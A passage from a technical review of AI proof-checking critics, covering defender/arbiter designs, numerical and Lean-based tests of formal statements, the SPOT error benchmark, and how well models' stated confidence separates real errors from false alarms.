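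Ward gives one detailed example, a 2020 paper by Sanjoy Baruah on scheduling. The paper turns the question of whether a set of jobs can meet its deadlines into a system of constraints. For two jobs i and j on the same processor, the variable xᵢⱼ equals 1 if i comes before j and 0 otherwise. The published constraint was

xᵢⱼ + xⱼᵢ ≤ 1,

which rules out each job coming before the other but allows both variables to be 0. In that case neither job comes first, and the constraints meant to keep them from overlapping have no effect.

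Proofreader's counterexample has two jobs that each take 3 units of time and must both finish by time 5. On one processor the later job finishes at time 6, so the deadline cannot be met, but the published constraints accept the jobs when both variables are 0. A reader can check this in a minute or two. Replacing ≤ with = fixes the error. Baruah's errata list did not include the problem when Ward first ran the tool. It now includes an error that occurs when jobs start at the same time, which Ward regards as the same defect.

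The example shows that the tool can produce an objection that is easy to confirm, but not how many of its objections are false. Ward ran early versions on large parts of several researchers' publications and obtained what he calls a non-trivial number of findings, but withheld the totals until experts, in many cases the original authors, have reviewed the findings. He also reports no comparison of the tool with and without the defender and arbiter, so their effect on false alarms is unmeasured.

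### How a defender can argue away a real error

The defender has to make the best case for the paper even when the paper is wrong. In the proof about primes, it might reply that it is well known that every number with remainder 1 has a prime factor with remainder 1. This is false, but it sounds like the kind of standard fact that authors leave out. If the arbiter accepts it, the real error is left off the author's list.

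A defender cannot explain away the counterexample 21, because no standard fact changes its factors. An objection that only alleges a missing justification is easier to dismiss wrongly. The defender may cite a theorem whose conditions the paper does not meet, or supply a correct argument that the paper does not contain. In the second case the paper's theorem still holds, but the proof as written has a gap. The pseudo-formal method guards against both by requiring its calibrator to quote a passage that answers the objection.

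All of Proofreader's agents are Claude models, so they can share a misconception, as DeepSeek's verifier and meta-verifier can. Proofreader has an adversarial mode that decides close cases against the paper. This mode should dismiss fewer real errors but raise more false alarms.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the author. Let p be the precision before the arbiter rules, r the share of false alarms it dismisses, and s the share of real errors it dismisses. As in the first section, t and f are the times needed to confirm a real objection and dismiss a false one, and B is the value of a repair in minutes. For each objection on the original list, the arbiter saves the author (1 − p)rf minutes on average and loses ps(B − t). It helps if

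r/s > p(B − t)/((1 − p)f).

At a precision of 0.5, with t and f both 20 minutes and a repair worth 400 minutes, the right-hand side is 19. An arbiter that dismisses 76% of false alarms must therefore dismiss fewer than 4% of real errors to be worth using. If a repair is worth only 40 minutes, the right-hand side is 1, so any arbiter that does better than chance saves the reader effort. The same is true when a repair is worth 400 minutes but the critic's precision is only 0.05. A strict filter is thus more suitable when the critic is unreliable or the reader is casual than when an author is about to publish.

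### Numerical tests of formal statements

Infobae reports that by late November, about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's release had computer-checked proofs in the formal language Lean. When Lean accepts a proof, nobody needs to look for an invalid step in it. But Lean checks only the proof of the formal statement, which may differ from the theorem in the paper. A translation can drop a condition or change a sign, and the resulting statement can still have a valid proof.

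In *Beyond LLM Judge*, Mei and Douglas (2026) test formal statements by calculation. A program converts a Lean statement into numerical functions, picks points in the stated domain, and compares the two sides of the claimed equation. If the sides differ and the conversion was correct, the statement is false. The test does not check the proof. The theorem about primes is true, so it would pass any such test despite the error in its proof.

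A failed test gives a person specific numbers to check. While translating the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, a standard reference work, Mei and Douglas found a printed formula that equated a sum with the function θ₄. For one input, the sum was 1.5982 and θ₄ was 0.3972. The sum matched another function, θ₂, to more than 25 decimal places, and the library's committee confirmed the misprint. Brent used the same kind of numerical test to refute the identity behind a claimed proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis.

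Mei and Douglas also ran the test on existing datasets that pair ordinary mathematical statements with Lean versions. They compared it with checks in which a language model either judges the Lean version directly or translates it back into English and compares the translation with the original. Experts then reviewed the flags on pairs listed as correct.

| Dataset | Check | Flags on pairs listed as correct | Judged false alarms |
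|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond Compilation | Numerical | 41 | 0 |
| Beyond Compilation | Language models | 50 | 25 |
| RLM25 | Numerical | 12 | 4 |
| RLM25 | Language models | 367 | 143 |

All 41 numerical flags in Beyond Compilation, a set of graduate-level problems, pointed to real defects. In RLM25, which comes from research-level formalisation projects, 8 of the 12 flags did, according to the paper's text, although its table lists only 7. The four false alarms came from errors in matching the projects' data structures to numerical functions. So when a numerical objection is wrong, the error may be in the testing program, and a mathematician who looks only at the statement won't find it.

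A pair listed as correct could still have been wrong. In Beyond Compilation, the listing came from an earlier AI judge. RLM25 has no labels, so Mei and Douglas assumed that all its pairs were correct.

Most of the 41 flagged statements in Beyond Compilation were defective in the original wording. One problem claims that, for a suitable function f with f(0) ≠ 0, there is a constant C such that

|1 − (the Taylor polynomial of f of degree m)/f(0)| ≤ C|z|ᵐ⁺¹

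for every m and every z with |z| ≤ 1. For f(z) = eᶻ and m = 1, the left side is |1 − (1 + z)| = |z|, so C would have to be at least 1/|z|. No constant is large enough as z approaches 0. The Lean version translated this false claim faithfully, so every method that compared the two versions accepted it, and only the numerical test objected. The test can therefore reveal either a bad translation or a false source, and a person has to decide which.

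The test's high precision comes with low recall. In RLM25, all the checks together led experts to 205 defects, and the numerical test found seven or eight of them. It cannot handle most statements about limits or infinite sums, and it can miss a formula that fails only at isolated points. It also cannot detect that the Lean version covers a smaller domain than the original, since the formula holds at every point the test samples. The numerical test cost about 20 cents per statement, compared with 4 cents for one direct judgment by GPT-5.5, but 20 cents is cheap if it saves a person 20 minutes.

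Another mechanical test looks for theorems that are true only because their assumptions can never all hold. One Lean theorem about the zeros of a Fresnel integral assumed that all the zeros in a quarter of the plane were listed in order of increasing real part, whereas the source orders them by absolute value. Some zeros have real parts arbitrarily close to 0, so no zero can come first in the list, and the assumptions contradict each other. Lean accepted the proof because anything follows from a contradiction, and the language models judged the translation faithful.

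Mei and Douglas's program caught the problem by replacing the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and finding that the proof still worked. This test is less precise than the numerical one. On pairs listed as correct, 10 of its 11 flags in Beyond Compilation and 8 of its 12 in RLM25 were false alarms. Many legitimate statements follow directly from a definition, and the program can wrongly flag them as empty.

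Mei and Douglas accept a statement only if no check objects to it. On Beyond Compilation, 1.9% of the statements they accepted were listed as incorrect, compared with 4.4% for GPT-5.5 alone. But they flagged 38.4% of the statements listed as correct, while GPT-5.5 alone flagged 11.4%. They consider this acceptable because other agents sift the flags and fix simple mistakes before an expert sees the rest.

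### When Lean rejects a sound step

Lean can also check the individual steps of an informal proof, if a model translates each step. Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, used this to produce data for training critics without human labels. They had Claude models write proofs in which each sentence of ordinary mathematics was paired with a Lean step. The models got no feedback from Lean, so they could not repair their mistakes.

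Lean then checked the steps in order. If one failed, another model used the error message to classify the fault as mathematical or only in the Lean code. It could repair a syntax error once. If the fault was mathematical, that step and all later ones counted as incorrect. In one example, an algebra proof included the unjustified claim that an operation leaves an element x unchanged. Lean could not complete the step, and the claim did need an argument.

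Many other failures were unrelated to the mathematics. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues sampled 30 failed steps from each of six classes and asked Claude Opus 5, without showing it the labels, whether each step was correct and justified.

| Reason given for the failure | Steps judged sound, of 30 |
|---|---|
| Formalisation: rewriting in the wrong direction | 28 |
| Formalisation: misapplied theorem | 26 |
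| Formalisation: other | 26 |
| Formalisation: misuse of automation | 23 |
| Mathematics: unjustified assumption | 13 |
| Mathematics: invalid bound in an inequality | 13 |

The judge considered between 77% and 93% of the steps in the four formalisation classes sound. If a critic had reported each formalisation failure as a flaw in the proof, most of its objections would have been false alarms.

As an example of the first row of the table, suppose a proof has established that a = b, and the next claim contains b but not a. If the Lean code says to replace a with b, Lean stops with an error because there is no a to replace. The equation is still true, and the opposite replacement would work. Similarly, a mathematician sees at once that a prime dividing N − 1 cannot divide N, but an automatic procedure may fail to find the short argument, or the translation into Lean may use the wrong procedure.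 A failed Lean step therefore shows that one attempt at a formal proof did not work, but not whether another would.

If Lean accepts a step, that is a good reason to delete an objection to it, as long as the translation is faithful. Rejection is much weaker evidence and a poor reason to raise an objection. In a separate audit of 99 whole proofs, Claude Opus 5 disputed only one of the 52 that had passed. It found an error in 27 of the 47 that had failed and none in the other 20.

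Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues removed every proof whose first failure belonged to a formalisation class, just over a third of the failed proofs. Some false alarms must remain, because the judge also found 13 of 30 steps sound in each of the two mathematical classes. The researchers attribute most of these to their classifier putting correct steps in the wrong class. If the two classes are typical of the rest, more than two in five of the remaining reported errors are false alarms.

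But that estimate relies on an AI judge whose verdicts no person checked. A lenient judge would make Lean's failures look less meaningful than they are. Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model in the same series, accepted most of the flawed proofs in Kong and colleagues' tests.

The labels were still good enough to train a better critic. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained one small model on them and another on PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 human judgments of steps in shorter solutions. The model trained on Lean's labels scored higher on four of five benchmarks, including Hard2Verify, where it reached 72.8%, averaged over flawed and sound proofs, compared with 63.1% for the other model. It scored lower on ProcessBench, by 74.9 to 83.0. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity. Lean doesn't exempt obvious steps from justification, so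 a critic trained on its labels may learn to object to omissions that a mathematician would allow.

Lean can refute a step only when given a proof that the step is false. The counterexample 21 gives a short proof that the step from N to r is false. If a critic attached such a proof to its objection, the reader would only have to check that the Lean statement contradicts what the author wrote.

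## Whether stated confidence marks the real errors: the SPOT benchmark

A program can test a counterexample and Lean can confirm a step, but a person still has to judge most objections to a research proof. If there are many objections, that person needs to know which are most likely to be right. One option is to have the critic state its confidence in each objection, meaning its estimate of the chance that the objection is right.

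A reader can check the objections in order of confidence, highest first, until time runs out, or read only those above a cut-off. The first section derived such a cut-off from the reader's own costs. In its examples, the cut-off was a 5% chance that the objection is real for a reader who badly wants the error repaired, and 50% for one who cares less.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely a critic's stated confidence matches how often it is right. About 80% of the objections that a well-calibrated critic puts at 0.8 are real. Discrimination is the degree to which a critic gives real errors higher confidence than false alarms, whatever the absolute numbers. A critic can have either property without the other, as two invented critics show. Both raise the same ten objections, four of which are real.

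| Objection | Real? | Confidence of critic A | Confidence of critic B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.99 | 0.6 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.98 | 0.6 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.97 | 0.2 |
| 4 | Yes | 0.96 | 0.2 |
| 5 | No | 0.95 | 0.6 |
| 6 | No | 0.94 | 0.6 |
| 7 | No | 0.93 | 0.6 |
| 8 | No | 0.92 | 0.2 |
| 9 | No | 0.91 | 0.2 |
| 10 | No | 0.90 | 0.2 |

Critic A ranks its objections perfectly, giving every real error a higher confidence than every false alarm. But it is badly calibrated, because its average confidence is 0.945 and only 40% of its objections are real. Critic B's average confidence is 0.4, which matches the four of its ten objections that are real. But two of the five objections it rates at 0.6 are real, and so are two of the five it rates at 0.2, so its higher-confidence objections are no more likely to be real.

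Researchers often measure calibration by the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort the objections into groups by stated confidence and compute

ECE = Σ (n_g/n) × |share real in group g − average confidence in group g|,

where n_g is the number of objections in group g and n is the total. Zero is best. With groups a tenth wide, critic A scores 0.545 and critic B 0.2. A common measure of discrimination is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen real error has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen false alarm, with ties counting as half. Critic A has an AUC of 1 and critic B an AUC of 0.5, the value for guessing. A critic that put all ten objections at 0.4 would have a perfect ECE of 0 and also an AUC of 0.5.

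Checking objections in order of confidence requires only discrimination, meaning that real errors tend to get higher confidence than false alarms. If each objection takes 20 minutes to check, a reader following critic A's order finds all four real errors in 80 minutes, while one following critic B's order takes 180 minutes on average. But the reader can't tell from the order when to stop, because critic A's fifth objection looks about as likely to be right as its fourth.

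A cut-off based on the reader's costs needs both properties. A reader who checks every objection rated above 0.5 has to read critic A's whole list, but reads five of critic B's objections and misses two real errors. Calibration alone is enough to estimate how many real errors a list contains, because calibrated confidences add up to that number. Critic B's confidences add up to 4 and critic A's to 9.45.

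Poor calibration is the easier fault to repair. After checking enough of critic A's objections, a user can treat those scored above 0.955 as almost certainly right and those below as almost certainly wrong. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) divides the average squared error of a confidence score into noise in the outcomes, information the score leaves out, and calibration error. Relabelling the scores can remove only the calibration error. It reduces critic A's average squared error from 0.51 to 0, but critic B's only from 0.28 to 0.24, because the best relabelling for critic B gives every objection a score of 0.4.

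### Ninety-one errors that authors admitted

SPOT, a benchmark that Son, Hong and colleagues introduced in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (May 2025), includes an analysis of confidence as well as of errors found. They collected papers that their authors had withdrawn from arXiv and papers that readers had criticised on PubPeer, a website for comments on published research. They kept an error only if the paper's author had acknowledged it and a reader could identify it from the paper itself. The benchmark contains 91 errors in 83 papers from ten fields. Of these errors, 59 led to errata and 32 to retractions; 37 involve equations and proofs, and 27 involve duplicated figures.

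Ten models each read the text and images of every paper in eight separate runs. They were told to report only flaws that undermine the paper's scientific validity, with a location and a description for each. An objection counted as correct if its location matched a known error and GPT-4.1 judged that its description matched too. The table shows five of the models. Its last three columns give the share of known errors found in one run or in at least one of four runs.

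| Model | Precision | Recall | All papers, four runs | Mathematics papers, one run | Mathematics papers, four runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 6.1% | 21.1% | 37.8% | 34.3% | 67.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.1% | 10.1% | 25.9% | 11.3% | 38.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking | 3.0% | 6.0% | 18.6% | 0.6% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.8% | 6.0% | 17.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.0% | 0.9% | 3.3% | 0% | 0% |

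OpenAI's o3 had the best precision and recall of the ten early-2025 models tested. Google's later tests on SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers reached far higher recall. Mathematics was already o3's strong subject, though judging by the percentages, the mathematics papers contain only about 20 of the errors. The breakdown by subject does not include precision.

At a precision of 6.1%, a reader who took 20 minutes to check each objection would spend about five and a half hours per confirmed error. The true time was probably somewhat lower, because Son and colleagues counted every objection that matched no known error as false. They defend this choice with case studies in which experts found only one real error missing from the list of known errors, a wrong unit in a materials paper.

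Another SPOT example suggests that the benchmark's list of recorded errors misses even more real ones. In a paper that argues against the greenhouse effect, the recorded error is a logarithm to the wrong base, which o3 found. But o3 also objected that the paper confuses how long a molecule of carbon dioxide stays in the air with how long a raised concentration lasts. That objection is standard climate science, but the scoring rule counts it as a false alarm.

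The models missed some errors because the papers were long. When the models received only the page containing the error, o3's recall rose by 8.5 percentage points and its precision by 3.7. This experiment left out equations and proofs, since a single page of mathematics often depends on notation defined elsewhere.

### What "uniformly low" confidence means in SPOT

Son and colleagues describe the models' confidence as uniformly low, which sounds as if the models doubted their own objections. But the models did not state this confidence. The researchers calculated it from the number of runs, out of eight, that found each known error. If c runs found the error, its confidence is the chance that at least one of K runs drawn from the eight is among them:

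confidence = 1 − C(8 − c, K)/C(8, K),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

| Runs that found the error | Confidence at K = 1 | Confidence at K = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 8 of 8 | 1 | 1 |

Low confidence therefore means that few runs found the error. A model could describe an error with complete certainty in one run, miss it in the other seven, and get a confidence of 0.13. Pairing six of the models with each paper gives 498 cases. Only two, both from o3, reached full confidence.

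SPOT also plots this confidence against the share of errors found in four runs and calls the result calibration. But the average confidence over all known errors itself estimates the share found in K runs, so the plot compares two detection rates from the same eight runs. The formula scores only known errors, so SPOT can't show whether real errors get higher confidence than false alarms, which is what a reader with a long list of reported errors wants to know.

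The models were erratic at finding real errors. Doubling the share of errors found in one run and subtracting the share found in at least one of two runs gives the share found in both. On mathematics papers, o3 found 34.3% of the errors in one run and 53.3% in at least one of two, so it found about 15.3% in both. An error that o3 found once therefore had about a 45% chance of being found again in a second run. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the chance was only about 13%, barely above the 11.3% expected if finding an error in the first run made no difference to the second.

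### How well models judge their own answers

The tests in earlier sections measured precision, recall or severity labels, but not whether a proof critic's stated confidence separates the real errors it finds from its false alarms. Direct tests of this appear to be scarce, so the closest evidence comes from models that solved problems or graded answers.

Models tend to be most overconfident on hard problems. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of eleven models, found an average stated confidence of 88% and an average accuracy of 79%. In one task, the models guessed a person's age at death from their sex and current age, and stated the chance that the guess was close enough. When the guess had to be within one year, their average confidence was 34.2%, but the actual chance was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years,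 they were underconfident, with an average confidence of 80.5% and an actual chance of 92.0%. The newest models in the study date from 2025.

For a critic, this pattern would mean that confidence is most exaggerated on the hardest proofs, where the reader is least able to correct for it. But in one part of the study, the models judged answers supplied by someone else, about half of them deliberately false, and tended to overestimate the chance that the answers were right. This hints at a different bias, one that would lead a critic to miss errors rather than raise false alarms.

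A newer result from research mathematics shows much greater overconfidence. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested a frontier model on 100 research conjectures. The model estimated its chance of resolving a conjecture at 61.7% on average, but it resolved 10.3% of them.

The model's confidence was still somewhat informative. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, was 0.351. If it had stated 0.617 every time, the score would have been about 0.357. A score below that is possible only if the resolved conjectures had a higher average confidence than the rest. A reader could therefore expect some help from ranking the conjectures by confidence, but couldn't tell from these figures how much.

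A test on theoretical computer science shows the opposite case, good calibration without evidence of discrimination. In *TCSAlgBench*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to prove 398 theorems from recent papers and state their confidence in each proof. An AI verifier then accepted or rejected the proofs. The calibration error in the table is a variant of ECE that takes the square root of the average squared gap.

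| Model | Reasoning setting | Calibration error | Proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | high | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | xhigh | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | xhigh | 4.3% | 15.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | max | 10.8% | 18.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | xhigh | 19.1% | 10.8% |

Claude Opus 4.8 looks best calibrated, but a model that gave every proof 2% confidence would do just as well when only about 2% are accepted. Yang and colleagues warn that the low error doesn't show that the model can pick out its rare successes. A critic whose objections are mostly false can likewise achieve a low calibration error by doubting all of them equally. The labels also come from an AI verifier. One of the researchers checked ten accepted proofs from a related experiment and found all ten correct, but only a similar check of rejected proofs would show how often the verifier raises false alarms.

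Grading is closer to criticism, because the model judges work it did not write. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026) had seven open models decide whether students' science answers met particular requirements. They compared three measures of confidence: a figure from 1 to 10 that the model stated, the share of five grading runs that gave the majority verdict, and the probability the model assigned to the word "yes" or "no" as it gave its verdict. The AUC figures below are simple averages over three datasets and two size classes of model.

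| Measure of confidence | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated by the model | 0.166 | 0.61 |
| Agreement over five runs | 0.229 | 0.56 |
| Probability of the verdict word | 0.235 | 0.60 |

All three rank verdicts only slightly better than guessing. An AUC of 0.61 means that when a right verdict is paired with a wrong one, the wrong one has the higher confidence about four times in ten. The models are small by current standards, and the answers are short and come from school or introductory university science, so a strong critic of research proofs could do better or worse.

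Word probabilities have ranked answers better on other tasks. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, tested five small open models on classification, trivia and school mathematics, and found average AUCs between 0.75 and 0.81. Calibration was poor, which they attribute largely to reinforcement learning, because it rewards a model for favouring the best answer rather than for matching probabilities to frequencies. After ordinary training on correct examples, one model's ECE fell from 0.163 to 0.034 and its AUC rose from 0.81 to 0.88. If they are right, critics trained by reinforcement learning may need such a correction. For example, the reward for DeepSeek's verifier has no term for confidence.

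How confident a model sounds cannot replace a numerical confidence score. In one of SPOT's case studies, o3 called a correct formula a mistake without hedging. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) tested whether a more honest tone would help by rewording a model's least confident answers so that they sounded uncertain. This did not make it easier for readers to tell right answers from wrong ones, because the models' confidence was often a poor guide to which answers were wrong.

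### When several runs make the same objection

A reader can also run the critic several times and trust the objections that recur. In the grading study, this took five times as much computing as asking for a confidence figure and gave a worse ranking. One reason is that all five runs gave the same verdict in 89.5% of cases, although roughly a quarter of the majority verdicts were wrong. Even if every split vote had led to a wrong verdict, about one in six unanimous verdicts would still have been wrong.

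Repeated runs of a model can vary in wording and in their route through the argument, but they share the same training, and so the same misunderstandings and gaps in knowledge. The false alarm from o3 mentioned above was that one of SPOT's papers had misstated the Eichler–Shimura isomorphism, a theorem that connects modular forms with the cohomology of certain spaces. Son and colleagues point out that texts on the internet rarely apply the theorem in a context like the paper's and may state it in a different form. If o3 compared the paper with the more common form, further runs would probably do the same.

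Repeated runs also read the same text. The conversion of another mathematics paper dropped the complex conjugates from an integral, and o3 objected that the formula was wrong and a theorem invalid. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported other conversion errors as mistakes in the paper. After the researchers improved the conversion, o3 reported no errors. Eight runs on the damaged text might all have raised the same objection, and even an unrelated model could have done so.

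Agreement therefore helps only if real errors recur more often than false alarms do. Suppose a share p of the objections from one run is real, a second run repeats a real one with chance r, and it repeats a false one with chance w. Among the objections that both runs raise, the precision is

pr/(pr + (1 − p)w).

The table takes a precision of 20% for a single run and r = 0.45, the approximate figure for o3 on SPOT's mathematics papers.

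| Chance that a second run repeats a false alarm | Precision among objections raised by both runs |
|---|---|
| 5% | 69% |
| 15% | 43% |
| 45% | 20% |
| 90% | 11% |

In the last row, agreement is a sign that an objection is false. Son and colleagues don't report how often false alarms recurred, so we can't tell from SPOT which row is realistic. In every row, the reader who ignores objections raised only once loses 55% of the real errors found in the first run. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the reader would lose about 87%.

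OSVerify avoids this loss because it votes on each objection, so only one run has to find each error. The votes measure how the model rates an objection after it has been raised, rather than how often the model raises it. They can still all be wrong if the model hasn't learned the relevant theorem.

### Setting a cut-off from checked objections

People can test a critic's confidence figures, however they were produced, by judging a random sample of its objections and working out what share are real at each confidence level. Each reader can then check only the objections at levels where that share is high enough to justify their own effort. In an invented example, mathematicians check 200 objections at 20 minutes each, which takes about 67 hours.

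| Stated confidence | Objections checked | Real | Share real | Share real if errors were a fifth as common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 60 | 36 | 60% | 23% |
| 0.81 to 0.9 | 60 | 21 | 35% | 10% |
| 0.71 to 0.8 | 50 | 6 | 12% | 3% |
| 0.7 or less | 30 | 1 | 3% | 1% |

A reader with a threshold of 50% should open only the top level, which contains 36 of the 64 real errors. A reader with a threshold of 5% should open the top three levels and would miss only one real error. Neither could have found these cut-offs from the critic's stated confidence, which is at least 0.71 even for objections that are real only 12% of the time. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues recommend setting thresholds from observed scores for this reason. In their tests, 86% of the stated and word-probability scores were above 0.8, so a cut-off at 0.5 would have hidden almost nothing.

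The lowest confidence level in the table had only one real error in 30 objections. A sample that small is compatible with a true share from about 1% to 17%, so a reader who wants to skip objections with less than a 5% chance of being right can't be sure that this level is safe to skip. Models also tend to round their confidences, which limits the choice of cut-off. In the task about ages at death, Michael and colleagues found that 61% of the confidences from reasoning models and 91% of those from other models were multiples of 5%.

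The sample must include objections below the cut-off, which the reader would normally hide. Otherwise, the reader won't learn how many of them point to real errors.

A cut-off that works in one field can fail in another, even with the same critic. In the last column of the table, real errors are a fifth as common and false alarms just as frequent, so only 23% of the objections at the top level are real. The reader with a 50% threshold should then check none of them, but under the old cut-off would still check about four for each real error. A critic may also be unfamiliar with the new field's conventions and raise more false alarms without lowering its confidence, as the overconfidence on hard tasks suggests.

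The grading study shows how much the material can matter. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues measured what share of verdicts a school could accept without review if no more than 10% of the accepted verdicts could be wrong. Using the larger models' stated confidence, the school could accept 31% of the verdicts on one set of short science answers, but only 4% on long chemistry answers.

A new model also needs a new sample, since a score of 0.9 from it may mean something quite different. To avoid collecting new human labels, Dey and colleagues train a separate model to predict which answers are correct, apply it to unlabelled cases from the new setting, and fit the corrected scores to its predictions. If that model overestimates how many answers at a given score are correct, the corrected score will be too high as well. They also found that a lower prediction error did not always lead to better decisions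 about which answers to review, so they test each correction on labelled cases before adopting it. For proofs, mathematicians would again have to provide those labels, which would take about 17 hours for every 50 objections.
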